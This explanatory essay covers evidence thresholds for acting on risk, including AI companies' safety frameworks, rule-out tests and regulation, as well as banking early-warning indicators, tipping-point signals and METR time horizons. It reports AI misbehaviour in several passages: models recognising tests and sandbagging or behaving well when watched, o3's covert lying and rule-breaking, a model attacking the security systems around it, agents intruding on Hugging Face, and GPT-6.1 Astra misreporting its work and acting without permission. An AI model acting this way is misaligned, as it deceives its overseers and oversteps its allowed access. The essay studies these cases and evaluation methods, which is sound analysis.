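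Supporters of immediate vaccination reasonably argued that waiting for an outbreak would lead to more deaths if one came. Flu can cross a country in weeks, while vaccinating 200 million people takes months, and a vaccine needs about two weeks to take effect. So even a 2% chance of an outbreak might have justified going ahead, at least for old and sick people. But nobody had arranged to reconsider that judgment in the autumn, and officials who had promised to vaccinate every American found it hard to propose anything less.

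Russell Alexander, an adviser at the March meeting, asked what would lead the committee to store the vaccine instead of using it, and got no clear answer. Neustadt later turned this into a general question for decision makers, asking what new facts, by what date, would make them change their plan. In 1976 the officials might have answered that vaccination would begin only if the virus had caused an outbreak somewhere by 1 September, and would stop if a serious side effect exceeded a stated rate. They could have written that down in March, before they had a program to defend.

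## Acting on tested capabilities: AI

Some AI companies have written down in advance which findings would change their plans, which the swine flu planners did not do. They test new models for dangerous abilities and publish rules for what they will do if they find any. Nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the rules depend mainly on what a model can do in a test.

### How an if-then commitment works

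Such a rule is an *if-then commitment*. If a model has a particular capability, the company must have particular safeguards in place and must delay the model until they are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. People who expect dangerous AI soon can accept the same rule as people who think it will never arrive, because the latter expect companies to have to do little more than run the tests.

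A company starts by naming a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the safeguards are required. Karnofsky's example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

The company then has to find out whether a model is near the threshold. In the most direct experiment, amateurs with basic equipment would try to make and release a biological weapon, some with the model and some without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. They can ask amateurs to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they test whether the model can answer difficult questions about biology and chemistry.

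The easier tests give better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but one that can answer them might still be no help to an amateur whose experiment has failed. A model may also do badly because the testers phrased the questions poorly or withheld useful tools, or do well because the answers were in its training data.

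Finally, the company decides what safeguards the result requires. In Karnofsky's example, it could release the model only if determined users would reliably fail to get the advice. It would also have to protect the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. If it could not do both, it should not even store the model. Since the tests are imprecise, a company can allow for error by acting when a model comes near the threshold.

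### What evidence triggers action at three companies

The leading examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025).

| Company | Evidence that triggers action | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own finding that a model has reached a threshold or, for sabotage by an AI system, that such sabotage is plausible | Applies the planned safeguards and publishes an analysis of the remaining risk |
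| OpenAI | Tests and expert assessments showing that a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level, or that OpenAI cannot rule this out | Adds safeguards before release (High), or during development as well (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind | An "early warning" test showing that a model may be near a critical capability level | Assesses the model further, and reviews a written safety argument before releasing a model that has reached the level |

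All three can act before they have proof of danger, but the standard can vary within one company. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage is met if a model could plausibly commit it. Its threshold for automated research is much harder to reach. AI models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. If models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year.

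In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only kept the overall pace steady by making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It admitted that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy lets Anthropic act when it expects the pace to double. This matters because a company that waited to observe a doubling would learn of the danger very late.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. The previous version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe,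 but no longer promises to stop if it cannot make that argument itself. Its reason is that the world may end up less safe if careful companies pause while careless ones continue. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and it does not.

This weakens the "then" part of the commitment. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who first proposed such policies, an original goal was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards, and a company has less reason to hurry if it can proceed without them. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judged it better to be honest about such limits than to keep promises nobody will follow. But it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

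OpenAI tightened its rules in 2026. That summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training, meaning evidence that a model does what people intend. It had also paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The company is rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

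OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major training run of this kind. Ideally these would be *safety cases*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim because they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants.

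Google DeepMind has also moved toward safety cases. Its 2024 rules left the choice of safeguards to the company's judgment in each case. Since September 2025, it has required a safety case review before it releases a model that has reached a critical capability level, and before some large internal uses of models that can speed up AI research.

### The rule-out test of May 2025

In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead required staff to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. This made its *rule-out test* explicit. In a rule-out test, an unclear result triggers precautions because the company has not excluded danger. The change let Anthropic use better tests as they appeared, but it gave outsiders less to check because there was no longer a fixed pass mark.

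Claude Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not make that case about weapons. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one trial described in the model's system card, participants spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. The average score was 25% for those with only the internet and 63% for those who also had Claude Opus 4.

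A good written plan does not show that its writer could build a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it explained that it could not clearly rule this out, though it had for every earlier model. It therefore released the model on 22 May with stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous conversations and more than 100 security measures to protect the model's weights. It did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards.

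If Anthropic had required proof of danger, it would have released the model with its ordinary safeguards, because nobody had shown that an amateur could use it to make a weapon. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, as it often is when testers have to use substitutes for the real task.

The cost-loss rule can show which approach fits a given safeguard. Suppose a model with the dangerous capability would add a 1% chance of a $1 trillion attack, an expected loss of $10 billion. If filters and extra security cost $100 million and would halve that loss, they are worthwhile once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 2%. Cancelling the model would prevent the whole loss, but if cancellation cost $5 billion, the chance would have to exceed 50%. An unclear test result can therefore justify filters without justifying cancellation.

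A rule-out test becomes less useful as models improve. Once all of them pass the easy biology exams, the exams no longer help to tell which models are dangerous, and developers must either run slow laboratory trials or treat every new model as dangerous. The rule also doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, considered OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misuse reasonable but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

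### When models can tell they are being tested

A company that rules out danger because a model passed a test assumes that the model would behave the same way outside the test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which undermines the frameworks of all three companies. A model might hide an ability in a capability test, or behave well in an alignment test because it expects someone to be checking.

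Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) point out in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected results. They had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI that trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions such as lying or secretly breaking rules. After the training, o3 took covert actions in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But models also took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

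Passing a test is less reassuring if a dangerous model might recognize the test. Suppose a regulator starts with a 10% probability that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model that didn't recognize the test would fail 90% of the time, and a harmless one would always pass. By Bayes' rule, a pass would then lower the probability of danger to 1.1%. But if a dangerous model would recognize the test half the time, and always pass when it did, it would fail only 45% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability only to 5.8%. If it would recognize the test 90% of the time, a pass would lower the probability only to 9.2%, and the test would hardly be worth running.

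Tests in which a model shows a dangerous skill do not lose their value in this way, because a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it can hide one it has. Failed alignment tests are harder to interpret, since a model might behave recklessly only because it treats the situation as a game. Developers can partly get around this problem by also monitoring models in real work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

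### The "Critical" rating for hacking

OpenAI applied a rule-out test to its model Astra on 7 August 2026. Under its framework, a model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that early results meant it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules while it ran more tests.

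By 1 September, OpenAI had positive evidence of Astra's ability to build cyberattacks, described in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI made a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

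Having a model attack real software gives far stronger evidence of danger than a biology exam. Testers can run such an attack safely on an isolated computer, but nobody can let a model make a biological weapon and release it. OpenAI could therefore get proof of danger within weeks, and the rule-out test ensured that stricter security was in place while it looked for that proof.

OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's first model to reach the Critical level. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not continue to develop a model that was still Critical after safeguards. OpenAI now lets a Critical model go ahead if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so the decision depends heavily on the evidence that the safeguards work.

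That evidence is good but incomplete. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds filters and monitoring.

OpenAI also gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Even if Astra did not recognize these as tests, no attempts in 100 of them would still be consistent with a rate of about 3%, by the rule of three. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong commentary, similarly objects that a higher score on alignment tests is not the same as being better aligned.

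The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided an outside check in December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Working unaided, both models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although the network had no deliberately planted way in. Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In the institute's view, the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

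However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result supports the rating, which is about ability, but it is weaker evidence about how often an attack on a defended company would succeed. It also came three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to inform the decision to release it.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

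OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour in tests. On 28 September it confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported the same day that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

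OpenAI cancelled the model without proof that it would cause a disaster. The evidence was still fairly strong, because a model that deceives its users even in tests may well do so elsewhere. OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem, since it could move on to a better model, GPT-6.2 Astra. That model came out in November, so customers waited only weeks. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have cancelled if the delay had been a year. In August, it promised to require stronger evidence of alignment but gave no number, so outsiders could not tell beforehand which results would stop a release.

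### Capability is only part of risk

A more basic limitation of capability thresholds is that they do not measure risk. The harm a model does also depends on how many people try to misuse it, how well safeguards stop them, and how well others can defend themselves.

Suppose a model raises an amateur group's chance of carrying out a biological attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If 50 groups try each year, the annual chance of an attack rises from 0.5% to about 5%. If only two groups try, it rises from 0.02% to 0.2%. The model's capability is the same in both cases, but the risk is about 25 times higher with 50 groups, and no test of the model can show how many groups there are. A capability threshold is a little like a rule that requires action on every asteroid above a certain size without calculating its orbit.

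In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider the alternative of stating how much risk is too much. A company might decide, for example, that its model must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They think such thresholds are better in principle but too hard to evaluate reliably, so they recommend using them to choose capability thresholds, which would remain the main basis for decisions. A company would then at least have to explain why it chose those capability thresholds. Anthropic now partly does this by publishing, every three to six months, its assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards.

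### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

A company can also argue that its model adds little to the risk that already exists. This added risk is called *marginal risk*, and the idea makes sense when the baseline is fixed. For example, withholding a model that only repeats what is in a library book protects nobody.

Comparing each new AI model only with other recent models can let a large risk build up in small steps. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 1%, and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level. The first release adds only 0.1 percentage points, and each later developer can point out that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%, and after 25 it is almost 11%, yet no developer has had to justify the total.

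Anthropic uses both kinds of baseline. Its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons compares a model's help with what a team could do if the best AI models were still those of 2023. But when Anthropic decides whether to proceed, it may consider the risk that competitors' models already pose. If industry-wide risk is high and this consideration plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its competitors and explain the benefits of proceeding. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must also approve. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

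These conditions show when a company is relying on marginal risk, but they don't limit how far total risk can rise. If only one company kept to a fixed baseline, it might lose business without making anyone safer, especially if people could already download an equally dangerous model. A regulator could remove that excuse within its territory by applying a fixed baseline to all developers.

### Whether lawmakers should wait for evidence

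Lawmakers risk acting too early or waiting too long, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma." California's governor, Gavin Newsom, faced it in September 2024 when deciding whether to sign SB 1047. Under the bill, developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including keeping the ability to shut a model down.

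Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also thought that a rule based on cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Lawmakers could correct that fault, but his first objection is harder to satisfy because he did not specify what the analysis would have to show.

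In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies control much of the information about their models and can choose what to disclose. There is also more evidence of harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

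The comparison with tobacco shows that an industry can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is wrong for AI. By the mid-1960s researchers had strong data linking smoking to cancer, and nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe. Casper and colleagues' advice on what to do first is more useful. They propose 15 goals for regulation, most of which would help governments find and study risks, for instance by making developers document their models and give outside researchers access.

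Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*. They want laws that generate evidence. Governments could encourage tests before release, require companies to disclose their safety practices, collect reports of harm and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Like other modest first steps, these measures take less evidence to justify than a ban, provided officials are prepared to act on what they learn.

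Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the article, and Sayash Kapoor have also argued against basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they argue that these estimates rest on personal judgment because there are no past cases to count and no established theory to calculate from. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records on other questions.

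A common reply is that nobody can avoid such judgments. A government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the probability were below the action threshold, whether or not it names a number. *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Scott Alexander, 2024) adds that a number communicates a judgment more clearly than words such as "unlikely", even when it doesn't come from a model. Both points are sound, but neither makes the estimates reliable. Estimates of 0.38% and 3% are both high enough to justify a cheap precaution against extinction, but they are too far apart to settle a dispute over a very expensive one. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

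They have since taken rapid progress in AI more seriously, without returning to probabilities of extinction. In *The Missing Quadrant in Responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but argue that people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They want institutional reform and more investment in society's ability to withstand harm, which can help even if the worst forecasts are wrong. But their approach relies on the slow pace they expect, because society might not have time to adapt if AI caused a catastrophe quickly, with no smaller failures first.

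### What the laws now require

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California law that mainly requires companies to disclose evidence. It took effect in January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they will do if it could. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a kind the law specifies.

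When these developers release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law requires each company to publish its own evidentiary standard and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for companies that don't follow theirs. It doesn't set a capability threshold or require a developer to prove that a model is safe. The public can compare the published standards, but a company with a weak one can still comply.

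The European Union's code of practice, published in July 2025, requires more. Signing is voluntary, but the code describes one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. For the most advanced models, signatories must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must define levels of risk in advance, test for them and leave a margin for error. The tests must try to bring out a model's full abilities and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms. Outside evaluators must usually take part. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the rules in both places, includes manipulation and loss of control among the risks it manages.

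Signatories may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must send their reasons to the EU's AI Office. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the scientists who warned about mirror life also wanted. The company still chooses what level of risk to accept, but must defend that choice to a regulator that can ask for more evidence.

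## Choosing leading indicators and testing whether they work

A test shows what one AI model can do now. A company or regulator needs a leading indicator to see danger further ahead. Banking is the best field for learning how well such indicators work, because economists can check decades of warnings against whether a crisis followed.

### The credit-to-GDP gap

The most studied indicator of banking crises is the *credit-to-GDP gap*. Economists take the total debt of a country's households and non-financial companies as a percentage of annual economic output (GDP), then subtract the long-run trend, because this ratio tends to rise over the decades as financial systems grow. If debt is 160% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 10 percentage points. A large gap suggests that lenders have been expanding unusually fast, often by lending to people and companies that will struggle to repay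 in a recession.

Economists turn the gap into a warning by choosing a threshold. In *Optimizing Credit Gaps for Predicting Financial Crises*, Beltran, Jahan-Parvar and Paine (2021) switched the signal on when the gap reached the threshold, left it on for two years, and counted it as correct if a crisis began within three years. They ignored signals in the two years after a crisis began, when debt and output move erratically. They took their baseline threshold of 9 points from earlier research.

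The right threshold depends on whether misses or false alarms are worse. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, put this into a *loss function*:

loss = θ × (share of crises missed) + (1 − θ) × (share of quiet periods with false alarms)

Here θ (theta) is the weight on misses, between 0 and 1. A central bank that never reacts misses every crisis, so its loss is θ. One that always acts as if a crisis were coming has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if following it gives a smaller loss than either.

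Alessi and Detken tested 89 indicators on data from 18 rich countries between 1970 and 2007. Banking crises were too rare to test against, so they tried to predict costly booms in share and property prices. They counted a boom as costly if economic growth over the next three years fell at least 3 percentage points short of its potential. With equal weights on missed booms and false alarms, the best indicator was a worldwide average of credit gaps. It exceeded its threshold in 82% of quarters in the 18 months before a costly boom and in 32% of other quarters. The first warning came about 16 months ahead on average. The loss was 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 32% = 25%, half the loss from ignoring the indicator.

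If θ is 0.2 instead, the same indicator with the same threshold has a loss of 29%, which is worse than the 20% from ignoring it. The best indicator for that weighting only reduced the loss to about 17%. Alessi and Detken thought most central bankers put less weight on misses than on false alarms. A central banker who misses a boom can still cut interest rates after the crash, but one who ends a boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. Whether an indicator is accurate enough to be useful therefore depends on how much weight its user puts on each kind of error.

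Drehmann and Juselius (2013), in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, compared indicators across 26 economies from 1980 to 2012. The credit gap was the best indicator at longer horizons, but closer to a crisis the debt service ratio (the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments) was better. A warning a few months ahead is too late for banks to build up much capital, but supervisors could still stop dividends or prepare emergency loans.

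### From the gap to a capital buffer

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank regulators, recommends using the gap to set the *countercyclical capital buffer*, extra capital that banks build up in a boom and can use in a slump. In its 2010 guide, the buffer is zero until the gap reaches 2 points, then rises in a straight line to a maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Between those limits,

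buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 1.25% of risk-weighted assets, or $6.25 billion for a bank with $500 billion of those assets. Because the buffer is capped, Ireland, whose gap reached about 57 points before the 2008 crisis, would have needed no larger a buffer than a country with a gap of 10 points.

Banks normally have a year to meet an increase in the buffer, while regulators can lower it at once. The Bank of England cut it from 1% to zero in March 2020 to help banks keep lending during the pandemic.

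Regulators do not have to follow the guide. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 2% in July 2023, although the British credit gap was well below zero. A long boom raises the trend, so the gap can stay negative for years after a crash even if new risks are growing.

### How the gap performed on new data

The trend is also hard to estimate in real time. Economists usually fit a smooth curve through past ratios, and the latest section of the curve is the least reliable because later data can change it. Beltran and colleagues cite research on the United States in which several methods would have signalled excessive credit in late 2001 and in 2003, but both signals disappeared once later data were included. The economist James Hamilton argues that the usual method, the *Hodrick-Prescott filter*, creates patterns that are not in the data. Others defend it for measuring credit gaps.

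Another problem is that researchers often choose the threshold after they know the outcomes. Alessi and Detken calculated each trend using only earlier data, but chose the thresholds using the same booms they then tried to predict. Their 82% and 32% are therefore probably better than a central bank could have achieved at the time.

The booms of 2005–07 were a fairer test because they were too recent to influence the thresholds. The global credit gap gave persistent warnings before the severe crisis that followed. A similar indicator based on the money supply had also done well on past data but gave no such warnings, so a central banker in 2007 would have had trouble knowing which indicator to rely on.

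Beltran and colleagues then tested whether the gap could identify countries in danger. They fitted the trend and threshold on data up to 2004 and applied them to data from before the 2007–08 crisis for 21 rich countries.

| | Banking crisis in 2007–08 | No banking crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Gap above the threshold | 8 | 5 |
| Gap below the threshold | 6 | 2 |

The gap was above the threshold in 57% of the countries that had a crisis and 71% of those that did not. The likelihood ratio was therefore 0.8, so a warning was, if anything, slight evidence against a crisis. With only seven countries in the second group, this could easily be chance. Some misses can be explained by the heavy losses of German and Swiss banks on American mortgage investments, which would not appear in a measure of borrowing at home. The gap did better as a warning for rich countries as a group, because credit was unusually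 high in 13 of the 21 and a crisis followed. In emerging economies, the standard version missed more than half of the crises.

### Why most alarms are false

Even with a better indicator, most alarms would be false, because crises are rare. Suppose an indicator detects 80% of crises and raises a false alarm in 20% of quiet years. The probability that an alarm is correct then depends on the base rate, the share of years in which a crisis occurs.

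| In 10,000 years | Crises in 4% of years | Crises in 0.1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Crises caught | 320 | 8 |
| False alarms | 1,920 | 1,998 |
| Chance of a crisis after an alarm | 14% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a crisis without an alarm | 1% | 0.025% |

In both columns, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds of a crisis fourfold. The results differ because the starting odds are so different.

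A 14% chance of a crisis is enough to justify quite expensive measures. Under the cost-loss rule, a $50 billion measure that would halve the loss from a $2 trillion crisis is worthwhile if the chance of a crisis is above 5%, so a government should take it only after an alarm. A $500 billion measure with the same effect, such as stopping most new lending, needs a 50% chance, so an alarm from this indicator wouldn't be enough to justify it. A $10 billion measure with the same effect needs only a 1% chance. It would roughly break even without an alarm, so the indicator hardly affects that decision.

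A 0.4% chance can justify only measures that are cheap compared with the possible loss. The $1 billion precaution in the earlier example, which had a threshold of 0.2%, becomes worthwhile after an alarm. But alarms will occur about every five years, and a catastrophe about once in a thousand years. The government therefore has to be able to afford to repeat its response, which could be extra monitoring or a detailed investigation, and officials have to keep taking alarms seriously after dozens of false ones.

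The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.5% for an alarm to mean a 14% chance of a once-in-a-thousand-years catastrophe. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 quiet years without a false alarm to show that the rate was that low. Testing the indicator in many countries or laboratories at once can shorten this, provided those cases are independent.

### Whether systems slow down before they tip

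Some scientists hope to find a warning sign that many kinds of collapse share, so that they don't need a long record of catastrophes. A clear lake, for example, can absorb fertilizer from nearby farms for years, then quickly turn green with algae and stay that way. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) argued that such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, a pattern called *critical slowing down*.

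The usual picture is a ball in a bowl. The bottom of the bowl represents the lake's normal state, and the steepness of the sides represents its ability to recover. As fertilizer builds up, the bowl becomes shallower, so the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. At the tipping point, one side has flattened completely and the ball rolls away.

Scientists can look for slow recovery in ordinary measurements. In a simple model,

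today's deviation = φ × yesterday's deviation + a random shock

where φ (phi) is the fraction of a disturbance that remains after a day. As φ rises toward 1, each day's measurement looks more like the previous day's, which statisticians call rising *autocorrelation*. The swings also become larger because old disturbances have not faded when new ones arrive. The variance, a measure of the size of the swings, equals the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples even though the shocks are no bigger.

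Experiments have confirmed the effect in living systems. Dai and colleagues diluted laboratory populations of yeast until they collapsed, and found that the populations fluctuated more widely and more slowly beforehand. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a Michigan lake to reorganize its food web. They compared the lake with a similar one that they left alone, and saw warning signs in the algae more than a year before the change was complete.

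Pace and colleagues (2017), in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings*, also tested whether people could act on the signal. They fertilized a lake and stopped as soon as the indicators crossed limits they had set beforehand. The algae soon declined. In another lake, where they kept adding fertilizer, a large bloom developed.

Critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, can warn of a tipping point only if the system approaches it gradually. A large enough shock can push even a stable system into a different state with no slowing beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, found no early warning in Greenland ice cores before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably triggered them. Guttal and colleagues found that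 US share prices became more variable before major crashes but did not show critical slowing down. The method can also give false alarms, because some systems slow down before a smooth change that does no great harm.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found a bias in much of the evidence for early warning signs. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, they simulated populations that were not approaching a tipping point and examined only the few that collapsed by chance. The usual warning signs appeared in those few far more often than they should have. A healthy population collapses by chance only after a run of shocks in the same direction, and such a run looks like slow recovery.

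A researcher who studies only lakes, fisheries or climates that collapsed can find warning signs that had no predictive value. This mistake is similar to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of seeing the evidence if the suspect is guilty with the chance that the suspect is guilty given the evidence. Researchers can avoid the bias by also examining systems that did not collapse, as the lake experiments did.

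Critical slowing down is therefore a reasonable basis for monitoring a lake under growing pressure. It offers little protection against the release of an engineered microbe, because that is a single event with no gradual approach to measure.

### What AI time horizons measure

The best-known indicator for AI tracks ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. In METR's earlier set of 228 software tasks, about four people typically attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable measurement for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

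The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for a year, the horizon would grow tenfold to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

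The growth rate is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

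Even people who follow the data closely can find it hard to use for forecasting. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. The later figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, so we can't use it to judge how far off the forecast was.

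Doublings in task length also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

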